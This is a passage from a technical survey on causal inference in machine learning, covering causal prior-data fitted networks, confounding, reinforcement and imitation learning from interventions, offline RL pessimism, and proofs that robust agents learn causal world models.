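Most of these differences are small relative to the standard deviations, which range from 0.13 to 0.38. Even so, it is impressive that a network can match specialised methods without any training on the dataset. CausalPFN is also fast, taking about 0.03 seconds to process 672 cases and make predictions for 75 more, according to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026).

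Do-PFN performed about as well in its own tests as methods that received the true causal graph. The tests included two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school admissions, but the "correct" answers for these came from models the researchers fitted using widely accepted graphs.

A later comparison was less favourable to the causal networks. In the default back-door tests of *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), CausalPFN had an error of 0.21, CausalFM 0.23 and Do-PFN 0.36. TabPFN, which was not trained on interventions, had an error of 0.14 when combined with a conventional causal estimator. In the front-door tests, a conventional estimator had an error of 0.23, compared with 0.37 for Do-PFN and 0.55 for CausalFM. CausalFM had narrowly beaten an estimator of that type in Ma and colleagues' tests, so the ranking depends heavily on the test.

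### When two equivalent models are both in the prior

If a simulator includes observationally equivalent systems that respond differently to treatment, the network averages their predictions. In the hospital example, the drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points if the third column records severity, but lowers it by 14 if the column records a complication caused by the drug. Suppose that 70% of the simulated systems that produce records like the hospital's are of the first kind and 30% are of the second. An ideal network would predict an effect of

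$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-14) = 2.8 \text{ points}$$

This prediction is wrong in both cases. If the designers had swapped the proportions of the two kinds of system, the network would have predicted −6.8 points from the same records, which would be a reason not to use the drug.

Ma and colleagues prove that this problem persists however much data the network receives. As the table grows, the predicted effect converges to the average effect across all equivalent systems, weighted by how often the simulator produces them. Even when a user knows that their data satisfy the back-door assumptions, the prediction will converge to the wrong effect if the simulator includes equivalent systems that violate those assumptions, unless their errors cancel out.

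In the instrument example, almost none of the original conclusion holds once the simulator allows for clinics that send letters mainly to healthier patients. The pills might do nothing if the patients who got letters would have had one fewer headache anyway. Ma and colleagues show that in a linear system of this kind, the same records are consistent with any effect size.

Robertson and colleagues accept that Do-PFN cannot determine an effect when the data are consistent with more than one value. They argue that an ideal network would express this uncertainty as a wider distribution. In their test with a hidden confounder, Do-PFN's distributions were wide, and its prediction intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should. But the test systems were also simulated, so this result applies to real systems only if they resemble the simulated ones.

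It can also be hard to tell why a distribution is wide. In the hospital example, the network would predict a 66.4% chance of recovery with treatment, the average of 70% and 58% weighted 70:30. A user could not tell whether that prediction reflected strong evidence for 66.4% or uncertainty between 70% and 58%. CausalPFN's output could show the difference, because it is a distribution over the average outcome. But CausalPFN's simulator excludes hidden confounders, so the output cannot show uncertainty about whether they exist.

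Ma and colleagues address this problem by restricting the simulator to a setting in which the data determine the effect. More data then bring the prediction closer to the truth if the user has chosen the right setting, but narrow it around a wrong answer if not. Do-PFN's predictions would be less precise in both cases.

*Joint Learning* extends this approach by training a network on a case's outcomes with and without treatment together, while Do-PFN and CausalPFN predict one outcome at a time. Predicting how the two outcomes are related in a single patient depends even more on the simulator, because nobody can observe both. In the earlier example of the untreated severe patient, the chance that the drug would have saved her was one in six or one in two, depending on how the model assigned noise. A network's answer would depend on which way of assigning noise its designers had simulated more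 often.

### Simulators with too little confounding

The simulator can bias the result even if the user has recorded every confounder. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, studied whether the simulator's influence disappears as data accumulate. They call an estimator frequentist-consistent if, with enough data, its distribution for the average effect matches that of a standard method with no prior. They found that existing PFNs can fail this test.

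The reason is that random simulators seldom produce strong confounding. A simulator that draws the rules for treatment and outcome separately will rarely make both depend strongly on the same covariates. Melnychuk and colleagues measured confounding as the true average effect minus the raw difference between treated and untreated cases. In the hospital, this is 10 − (−14) = 24 points, or about half a standard deviation of the outcome. They drew 512 datasets of 10,000 cases from each simulator they examined, and the values clustered tightly around zero. A network trained on such data tends to underestimate confounding, and the resulting bias may shrink too slowly to become negligible.

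Their correction uses the probability that each patient would receive treatment. Suppose a network ignored severity and predicted 58% recovery for every treated patient. The correction compares this with what happened and gives more weight to patients who were unlikely to get the treatment they got:

- Treated mild patients recovered 32 points more often than predicted. There are 100 of them, and each counts five times because only one mild patient in five got the drug.
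- Treated severe patients recovered 8 points less often than predicted. There are 400 of them, and each counts 1.25 times because four severe patients in five got the drug.

Over all 1,000 patients, this comes to (100 × 5 × 32 − 400 × 1.25 × 8) / 1,000 = 12 points, which raises the prediction for treating everyone from 58% to the correct 70%. The same calculation for untreated patients lowers the prediction from 72% to 60%. Both corrections work only because the table includes severity.

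Melnychuk and colleagues apply the correction to many plausible versions of a network's predictions to get a distribution for the effect. They tested it on 77 datasets with simulated outcomes. Among the TabPFN variants, one of the two corrected versions came closest to the standard method's distribution in 71% of runs. CausalPFN's results were mixed, and with one setting the uncorrected version came closest in 54% of runs. The researchers think CausalPFN needed less correction because it had trained on interventions and these datasets resembled its simulator. On other synthetic data, one source of error in the corrected TabPFN estimates began to grow again beyond about 5,000 cases, because TabPFN estimated treatment probabilities poorly when they were close to 0 or 1.

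### A test based on patient records

Balazadeh and colleagues describe CausalPFN's uncertainty estimates as calibrated, meaning that a 95% interval should contain the truth about 95% of the time. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, using simulations based on real patients. One was based on 570 patients who had undergone an endoscopic procedure and concerned how an additional incision affected their risk of pancreatitis. The other was based on 2,260 patients with breast cancer and concerned how chemotherapy affected the risk of recurrence or death within five years.

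For each group, the researchers calculated how often each type of patient received the treatment and how often each outcome followed. They treated these frequencies as the truth and drew 1,000 artificial datasets of each size from them. They therefore knew the true effect and had ensured there was no hidden confounding, which CausalPFN requires. They compared CausalPFN with logistic regression, a standard statistical model, followed by the same kind of adjustment as in the hospital example.

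| With 1,000 patients | Pancreatitis | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN: 95% intervals containing the true effect | 54.3% | 67.6% |
| Logistic regression: 95% intervals containing the true effect | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Average error with no adjustment | 6.0 points | 10.5 points |
| Average error of CausalPFN | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |

CausalPFN removed about half of the confounding bias in the first case and four-fifths in the second. In the pancreatitis simulations, its intervals became less reliable as the number of patients rose from 200 to 1,000. The average error stayed at about 3 points while the intervals became less than half as wide, so the share containing the true value fell from 76% to 54%. This pattern would be expected if the network underestimates confounding, but Mourao and colleagues did not test that explanation. The intervals would have been too narrow even without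 the bias.

A simple regression did much better than CausalPFN in two simulations with yes-or-no variables, even though the simulations satisfied CausalPFN's main assumption. Two such simulations cannot show how CausalPFN performs in general.

### Whether these networks need causal knowledge

Robertson and colleagues present Do-PFN as a way to estimate causal effects without knowing the causal graph, although the user still has to specify which columns are the treatment and the outcome. The causal knowledge comes from the designers, who wrote a probability distribution over structural causal models. That distribution is explicit prior structure, even though it contains no facts about drugs or hospitals and the network stores it only as weights. CausalFM requires the user to know more, such as whether a variable is a valid instrument.

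Users therefore need a way to detect a mismatch between the simulator and the world. Robertson and colleagues don't offer one. They say Do-PFN's performance depends critically on how well its simulator captures real causal systems, and they call for better benchmarks and for principled ways to design and validate simulators. They are optimistic partly because TabPFN, which also trained only on synthetic data, predicts well on real tables. But predicted effects can't easily be checked against held-out records the way ordinary predictions can.

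Users who have recorded all the confounders can use a conventional method to estimate how much confounding their data contain, then check whether the simulator often produces that much. They can also repeat Mourao and colleagues' procedure with their own records to find out how often the network's intervals contain a known effect.

For unrecorded confounders, Ma and colleagues recommend *sensitivity analysis*, which means calculating how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the hospital had not recorded severity, and a network predicted that the drug lowers recovery by 14 points. A hidden factor would reverse this conclusion if it were sufficiently harmful and sufficiently more common among treated patients. If the factor lowers everyone's chance of recovery by the same amount, the bias is that amount multiplied by the difference in how common the factor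 is. Here, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones are severe cases, and severity lowers recovery by 40 points, so the bias is 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. Correcting for it changes the estimated effect from −14 to +10 points. A doctor could judge whether such a factor is plausible, but nobody could tell from the table whether it exists.

These checks cannot detect when a simulator gives the wrong weights to equivalent systems, because those systems produce identical records. The hospital could detect such an error by giving the drug to some patients at random and comparing the results with the network's prediction.

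## Learning from an agent's own actions and from records of others' actions

An agent's actions produce evidence that passive records lack, so the agent does not have to rely on a prior to choose between equivalent causal models. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase that reward. It usually has no causal graph, but its experience can be interventional data, depending on how it chose its actions.

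### When fitting the data gives the effect of an action

Suppose the full state of an environment has a part $o$ that the learner observes and a hidden part $z$. A model trained to predict the next state $s'$ from $o$ and the action $a$ learns the first of these quantities, but a planner needs the second:

$$P(s' \mid o, a) = \sum_z P(s' \mid o, z, a)\,P(z \mid o, a)$$

$$P(s' \mid o, do(a)) = \sum_z P(s' \mid o, z, a)\,P(z \mid o)$$

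The two differ only in how they weight the hidden states. The weights match if the action reveals nothing about $z$ that $o$ doesn't already reveal. This is true of any action that depends only on $o$ and on independent noise, such as a coin toss.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, illustrate this with a ball game. A player shoots exactly when she is healthy and close to the goal, and scores if the goalkeeper is also unfit. Each of these three conditions holds half the time. A player who learns from her own shots knows whether she is healthy, and correctly predicts that a healthy player close to the goal will score with probability 1/2. A coach who can't see players' health also finds that half of all close shots go in. But if he ordered whoever was close to shoot, half of those players would be injured, and only 1/4 of the shots would go in.

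Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own experience is in the player's position, because it has access to the causes of its own actions. Reverse causation is not a concern either, since a later reward cannot have caused an earlier action. The result does not cover questions asked in hindsight. If the player shot and missed, she cannot work out from success rates alone whether a pass would have worked on that occasion, because the miss is evidence about the hidden state.

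An agent can easily break the condition by accident. Suppose it takes over prescribing at the hospital and, like the doctors, gives the drug mainly to severe cases. If it trains a predictor on treatments and outcomes but leaves out severity, it will learn the same misleading 58% and 72% from its own actions. It could fix this by including severity, or by using only the cases in which it chose the treatment by coin toss.

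The data are also interventional only with respect to the action. Suppose a robot works in a building where all the heavy doors are red. It can learn that a gentle push does not open a heavy red door, but it cannot learn there whether weight or colour is responsible. Its prediction for a light red door elsewhere thus depends on its inductive bias. Schulte and Poupart's argument is therefore compatible with the warning in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that agents without a causal model are prone to learn spurious correlations.

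### How many experiments reveal a causal graph

An agent that can set every variable can work out the whole causal graph. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, first presented in 2005), Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines calculated how many experiments this takes. In each experiment, the agent randomises some of the variables and records all of them. The calculation assumes no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and enough data from each experiment to detect every dependence.

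If the learner can randomise only one variable per experiment, $N-1$ experiments are enough for $N$ variables, and no strategy can guarantee success with fewer. If it can randomise any number of variables per experiment, it needs only $\log_2 N + 1$ experiments, rounded down.

Testing many pairs of variables at the same time reduces the number of experiments needed, for example from seven to four with eight variables. We number the variables in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the other two digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one of them and not the other. If the two stay related in that experiment whatever other variables we take into account, an arrow runs from the randomised one to the other. If they don't, there is either no arrow or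 an arrow in the opposite direction, and a fourth experiment, in which we only observe, shows which.

| Variables | One randomised at a time | Up to four at a time | Any number at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| 64 | 63 | 31 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 511 | 11 |

These are worst-case numbers of experiments, and one experiment can take many actions. In the earlier two-variable example, a single experiment took twenty trials. But an agent rarely needs the whole graph to choose well.

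Some systems build a causal graph from their actions. The method in *Learning by Doing* (2024) treats the policy's actions as interventions, infers a graph from the results, and uses it to improve the policy. The paper proves that the method can identify the correct graph and reports better performance than leading alternatives in a simulated fault-alarm environment.

Most agents cannot set variables directly. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents*, points out that an agent's actions are typically movements of its own body, so it must first learn which sequence of movements will, for example, set a switch. Lansdell also compared sources of evidence by training a network to tell apart two systems, each with three flashing pixels. In one system the third pixel copies the second after one step, and in the other it copies the first after two steps.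 With suitable settings, the two systems look identical to a passive observer.

The network learned to distinguish them within a few thousand trials, whether it disturbed the pixels itself or watched disturbances that came with a visible marker. When the disturbances had no marker, a version with blurred images took close to fifty thousand trials. Without disturbances, the network could not solve the task. Watching someone else's interventions can therefore be about as useful as carrying them out, at least if the observer can tell that they are interventions.

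### What an agent cannot easily learn by acting

An agent gets no direct evidence about actions it never takes, and rare effects are almost as hard to learn about. Suppose each use of an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a machine. After 1,000 uses, there is still a 37% chance that the agent has never seen it happen.

Delay makes an action's effect harder to detect because later events also affect the outcome. If an action changes the final reward and 99 more steps follow, each adding as much independent noise as the first, the total noise has 100 times the variance of a single step's noise. The agent then needs about 100 times as many trials to estimate the effect as precisely as it could without the delay.

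Acting also doesn't reveal the hidden state. Suppose an agent can see a machine's speed but not its temperature. When the agent rarely speeds the machine up, the machine is nearly always cool, and speeding it up is safe 99% of the time. If the agent then starts speeding it up constantly, the machine overheats and the 99% figure no longer applies. Every trial was an intervention, but $P(z \mid o)$, the probability of a given temperature at the observed speed, depended on the agent's earlier policy. The usual remedy is to predict from a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden state based on everything the agent has observed and done.

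Other agents cause a similar problem, because the effect of an action can change as they learn. In *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Briglia (2026) reports an experiment in which each agent learned a causal model from its own interactions. The models made learning safer and more efficient when the agents' goals partly overlapped. They helped less when the agents had to cooperate closely, because each model ignored the effects of other agents' actions.

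Some actions are too dangerous for an agent to try even once. In an earlier system, Briglia and colleagues gave an agent a causal model that predicted the reward from each available action, and the agent ruled out those that looked risky or unrewarding. This made exploration safer, but the researchers first had to train the model on interactions either in the same environment, which exposes the agent to some of the danger, or in a simplified one, whose mechanisms may differ from the real ones. Where neither is acceptable, the agent has to learn about dangerous actions from records of people who have already taken them.

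### An imitator that trusts its own guesses

Records of other people's actions contain interventions but often omit the reasons for them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example to show what can go wrong. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with each box equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A learner trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

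The learner finds that the expert opens each box half the time and always gets the prize. Both facts are correct, and they let it predict the expert's next game perfectly once the expert has chosen. Now suppose the learner has to play. It can't see where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by opening each box with probability 1/2. If it picks box 1 and treats that choice like any other entry in the records, Bayes' rule gives

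$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{pick 1}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1$$

The learner now predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, but its actual chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The location of the prize is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and the expert's success. The learner's own choice did not depend on the location.

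The remedy is to treat the learner's past actions as interventions and everything it observes as ordinary evidence. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact that only the expert knows, $a$ the learner's action and $o$ the result. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

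The second formula leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would have taken the action, so the learner can learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. Until it opens a box, its chance of finding the prize stays at 1/2.

A gambling example shows how self-delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others each pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know which machine is best starts by playing machine 3.

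| | Probability that machine 3 is best, counting own choice as evidence | The same, treating own choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After one loss | 33% | 8% |
| After one win | 82% | 43% |

In the middle column, losing *raises* the probability that the imitator assigns to machine 3 being the best. The imitator treats its own choice as if an expert had made it, and an expert would probably not have played machine 3 unless it was the best. This outweighs the evidence from the loss. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of twenty rounds for each method. The imitator that counted its choices as evidence settled on the wrong machine in two of its runs. With the correction, the imitator was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. The corrected method amounts to Thompson sampling over the five hypotheses about which machine is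 best.

The correction requires causal knowledge, because the learner has to assume that the prize was in place before anyone chose. If opening a box caused the prize to appear there, the "deluded" learner would be right, and the records of the expert's games would look the same.

Ortega and colleagues also describe *counterfactual teaching*, a way to train a network to make the correction without giving it a graph. The network predicts what the expert would do, then takes its own action, which determines what happens next. The expert, who knows $\theta$, reveals the action they would have taken at that point, and the training program penalises the network for giving that action a low probability. The expert must be available throughout training.

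A fixed set of recordings cannot replace the expert. Once the network picks a different box than the expert did, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Another recording in which the expert picked the same box as the network won't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues stress that confounding causes this problem, so more recordings would not solve it.

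The problem disappears if the observations reveal what the expert knew, for example if the boxes are transparent. It can also affect language models, whose actions are the words they produce. A model trained to predict human text may output a guess that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, then treat its own sentence as evidence about the menu, because people who write such sentences have usually seen the menu.

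### Copying the wrong cue

An imitator can fail even if it sees everything the expert sees, because it may not learn which parts of the scene the expert responded to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking accurately from this light, and may learn to brake only when it is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never brake for a pedestrian. A network trained without a view of the dashboard would have had to learn when to brake from the road.

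This makes imitation unusual, because more information can worsen performance. De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, which compared two driving networks in a realistic video game. The networks were identical except that one also received the car's recent path. That network predicted the recorded driving better, but when the networks drove, the one without the path travelled 1.9 times as far and averaged 3.4 collisions instead of 6.5. The collision counts varied widely, but the pattern matches what de Haan and colleagues found when they added the expert's previous action to the inputs in five simulated control tasks and games. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, so copying the last action is an easy way to predict the next one.

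Testing on more recordings from the same expert does not reveal the mistake, because the misleading cue works there too. To reveal it, the imitator has to act, or someone has to intervene on the cue. de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then let it act with different subsets and recorded the total reward. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, so they estimated how much each input helped instead of trying every subset. On two control tasks, after tens of attempts, the network performed nearly as well as an imitator that had never seen the misleading cue, and the method identified the true causes of the expert's actions. An alternative that learns by matching the expert's overall behaviour needed about 1,500 attempts on one of these tasks.

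The method has limits. The researchers had added the misleading cues themselves, and the method worked less well when each input mixed several real variables. It also requires letting a partly trained policy act, which would be dangerous on a real road.

Later methods replace these trials with other information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue, so its method can train entirely on recordings. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state of each demonstration and uses the results to hide misleading inputs. It works without further questions to the expert, a reward or a causal graph, but the experimenters must be able to set the starting state.

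Recordings of a person's actions may not show which cues the person relied on, so researchers have turned to people for more information. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee from recordings in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, because the recordings cannot show that the person cared only about the cup. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where demonstrators looked to steer the network towards what mattered to them. Gaze is imperfect evidence of a person's reasons, but it can help distinguish between cues that always occur together in the recorded actions.

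Learning from people's judgements can cause the same confusion. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study in which systems learned a reward function from people's preferences between pairs of robot behaviours. In all three tasks, the learned reward depended partly on features that did not matter to the people, even with many comparisons.

### Learning to choose from a fixed dataset

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded actions and results. The goal is to do better than the people in the records, not just imitate them, so the agent has to predict what would have happened if they had acted differently.

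An agent that learns only from records may have few or no examples of the actions it is considering. Its estimates for those actions can then be far off, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimate. Suppose a hospital has ten rarely used drugs that are all equally effective, and the errors in their estimated recovery rates are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The drug with the highest estimate will, on average, look about 15 points better than it is. An agent that could prescribe the drug would soon discover the error from patients' results, but an offline agent has no way to collect them.

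The standard remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering each action's estimated value according to how uncertain the estimate is. If a rare drug has an estimated recovery rate of 75%, give or take 20 points, and a common one has 70%, give or take 2, a pessimistic agent compares 55% with 68% and picks the common drug. Conservative Q-learning (Aviral Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lowers the estimated value of actions that the policy favours but the data seldom contain. MOPO (Tianhe Yu and colleagues, 2020) trains a world model and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. Under suitable assumptions, pessimistic methods can do nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover thoroughly, but the agent avoids unfamiliar actions that would have been better.

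Pessimism about small samples does not help with hidden confounding. If the original hospital records had no column for severity, the agent would compare 500 treated patients with 500 untreated ones, and each group's recovery rate would have a standard error of only about two points. Subtracting two standard errors from each rate would give about 54% with the drug and 68% without it, so the pessimistic agent would still withhold a drug that works.

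An agent that assumed the worst about confounding and compared the lowest possible recovery rates would still withhold the drug, although the true rates are 70% if everyone is treated and 60% if no one is. The treated patients who recovered make up 29% of all patients, and nobody knows how the untreated half would have done with the drug, so treating everyone could lead to a recovery rate as low as 29%. By the same reasoning, treating no one could lead to a rate as low as 36%.

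Confounding is a concern when the people in the records acted on information that the records omit. Schulte and Poupart describe an agent that learns to drive from drone footage, which shows the positions of cars but not their tail lights. Drivers brake when the tail lights ahead come on, so braking tends to occur in dangerous moments and may look less useful than it is. By contrast, the Go-playing system AlphaGo could safely begin by learning from games between masters, because the full position is visible on the board.

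Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, give a practical test for whether a learner can estimate the effects of actions directly from records. Ordinary conditional probabilities give those effects if the learner could carry out the recorded policy using only its own observations. Otherwise, the probabilities may be confounded. When they are, several models of the environment can fit the same records and recommend different policies, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Someone then has to supply causal assumptions or collect new data.

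### Learning how to experiment

A system can also learn a method for finding causes instead of learning the causes themselves. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network on thousands of small causal systems so that it would learn how to investigate a new one. This is called *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn.

Each system had five variables, one of them hidden, with effects of −1, 0 or 1 between them. This allows 59,049 graphs, of which the researchers kept 408 for testing. The network had four steps to gather information. In the interventional version, it could set one visible variable to 5 at each step and see the values of the other visible variables. The environment then set a randomly chosen variable to −5. The network had to pick the variable with the highest resulting value, and its reward was the value of the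 variable it picked. On average, random picks earn −1.25, and picks that only avoid the variable at −5 earn 0. Doing consistently better requires knowing how the change affected the other variables.

At test time, the researchers froze the network's weights, so anything it learned about a new system had to come from those four steps. They report that the network chose informative interventions and used the results to predict the effects of new interventions. Some versions could also draw causal conclusions from passive data. Giving every variable the same amount of noise may have made this easier, because equal noise can reveal the direction of effects in linear systems.

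The network in Dasgupta and colleagues' study learned by acting, whereas the agent that Lampinen and colleagues trained learned to experiment only by imitating recordings. Their argument for why this can work is short. Suppose every recording starts with an expert carrying out the interventions

$$do(X_1 = x_1),\; do(X_2 = x_2),\; \dots,\; do(X_n = x_n)$$

and suppose these are enough to identify the causal graph. An agent that copies this sequence on a new system will have all the information it needs to act well there. It can therefore succeed if it meets two conditions:

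- It carries out the experiments on systems it has never seen.
- It interprets results unlike those in its training data and chooses the right action.

Passive training does not rule out either of these in principle, so the question is whether real networks manage both.

The test used systems of five variables, A to E. The agent had five steps to experiment, then had to make a particular variable as large as possible by setting one variable to 4 or −4. D did not affect E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 graphs covered by the training recordings. In the test systems, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent also could not treat the variables as interchangeable, because each had its own input and its own actions. To succeed, it had to find through its own experiments that changing D changed E, then use that to choose its final action.

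The agent earned close to the highest possible reward on these systems. Simple rules could also do fairly well, such as repeating the experiment that had produced the highest value, or choosing the variable most correlated with the target. But the agent matched the expert's choices significantly more often than any of the four simple rules did.

This is consistent with the example of the two boxes, because the agent saw the reasons for the expert's choices. Lampinen and colleagues' expert did not know the causal graph in advance and had to discover it through experiments, whose results were in the recordings. Similarly, an imitator could safely learn from someone who opened a box at random, looked inside, and tried the other box if the first contained a frog.

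Further tests showed that the result depends on acting and on varied training data. When the researchers removed the experiments, or let the agent only watch the undisturbed system, its performance fell sharply. When they cut the number of training graphs from 1,277 to 428, the agent handled new links less well, and with 195 it did poorly. In another test with ten variables, a cue indicated which five were relevant, and the agent learned to experiment only on those, including in combinations it had never seen.

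Written explanations can supply information that the actions leave out. In a separate task, agents trained on recordings where the rewarded object had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning one feature, such as shape, later chose by that feature when a different object was unique in each. Lampinen and colleagues then gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, four worked examples of experiments in a similar game. It could apply the method to a feature that had never been the right one in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

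All of these systems were small, and the demonstrations came from programs written to experiment well. The agents were given no causal graph, but the researchers chose the range of systems the agents trained on, much as Do-PFN's designers did. The tests measured only the agents' choices, so they don't show whether the networks represent anything like a causal graph internally. Proofs about competent agents address that question more directly.

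## Proofs that a competent agent must have learned a model of its environment

We can learn what an agent knows about its environment from its choices, even if we can't interpret its network. Since 2024, several researchers have proved that if an agent chooses well under enough different conditions, or for enough different goals, we can reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices alone. The proofs apply regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

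In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, which people often take to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state, which is true even of a controller that always does the same thing. Others doubted that agents need models at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses.

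### Regret

The newer proofs measure competence by *regret*, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible policy. If $U$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, then

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

At the hospital, the best policy is to treat everyone, which leads to 70% recovery. The doctors' policy led to 65%, so its regret was 5 percentage points. Treating no one would have a regret of 10 points.

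The theorems require low regret across many settings because an agent can have low regret in a single setting without having learned a model of it. For example, an agent that always gave everyone the drug would have no regret at this hospital, even if it had learned nothing about severity or recovery.

### Finding where the agent's choice switches

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that is told how its environment has changed and has to choose well without further training. The change can be a *local intervention*, which alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to 1 or reversing its value. It can also be a *mixture* of local interventions, where the agent knows the probability of each but not which one took place.

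They prove that if an agent chooses optimally under every such mixture, its choices are almost always enough to determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that directly or indirectly affect the reward. The proof works by finding the mixture at which the agent switches from one choice to another.

Take the earlier example in which $X$ and $Y$ match in 90% of the records. Suppose an agent sees neither variable and earns 1 for guessing $Y$ correctly and 0 otherwise. We can find out what it expects $X$ to do to $Y$ as follows:

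1. Tell the agent that someone will set $X$ to 1. Let $p$ be the chance that $Y$ is then 1. If $p$ is above one half, the agent guesses 1.
2. Tell it instead that someone will set $X$ to 1 with probability $q$, and will otherwise set $Y$ to 0. The chance that $Y = 1$ is now $qp$.
3. Lower $q$ from 1 until the guess switches to 0. This happens when $qp = 1/2$, so $p = 1/(2q)$.

If $X$ causes $Y$, the agent switches at $q = 5/9$, which gives $p = 0.9$. If $Y$ causes $X$, or a hidden factor drives both, $p$ is 0.5 and the agent has no reason to prefer guessing 1 even when $q = 1$. We can therefore distinguish these cases using the choices of an agent that guesses well in all of them, but not using passive records.

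The same method works for the causes of $X$. Suppose a third variable, $Z$, affects $X$, and we infer from the switching point that $Y = 1$ with probability 0.74 when $Z$ is set to 1. We already know that $Y = 1$ with probability 0.9 if $X = 1$, and 0.1 if $X = 0$. Setting $Z$ to 1 must therefore make $X = 1$ with probability 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. To check that $Z$ has no separate effect on $Y$, we hold $X$ fixed and see whether changing $Z$ moves the switching point. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* describes this as an induction from the reward to its causes, then to their causes, and so on.

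The theorem has exceptions because a variable can affect the environment without affecting the best choice. For example, $X$ might change how widely $Y$ varies but not its average, while the agent's expected reward depends only on the average. Such cases require an exact coincidence, so they have measure zero.

If the agent has some regret, its switching point is less precise. In the example, an agent with regret of up to 0.05 may choose the guess with the lower expected reward whenever the two differ by at most 0.05. It could switch anywhere between $q = 0.53$ and $q = 0.58$, so our estimate of $p$ could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.95. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows roughly in proportion to regret when regret is small, and that weak causal links may become undetectable.

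They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under these interventions for any reward that depends on the same variables. An agent that has learned to adapt to the interventions for one reward therefore has enough information to pursue other such rewards.

### When the agent's actions change the environment

The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect any part of the environment that influences its reward. Forecasting satisfies this assumption, since predicting rain doesn't cause it, but most planning does not. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to planning because they had made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) later proved that adaptable agents must have learned a causal model even when their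 actions affect the environment.

Such actions make the agent's choices harder to interpret, because a choice both reflects what the agent expects and changes what happens. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a workshop paper by the same researchers, shows how interventions can separate the two. In its example, the agent's action $D$ affects $B$, $B$ may affect $A$, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if $D$ equals $A$.

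If someone sets $B$ to 0, the action can no longer influence $A$, and we can look for the switching point as before. The agent prefers $D = 0$ but switches at $q = 5/7$ when we mix in an intervention that sets $A$ to 1, so $A$ is 0 with probability 0.7 when $B$ is 0. The same procedure with $B$ set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1 that $A$ is 0, so $B$ must affect $A$.

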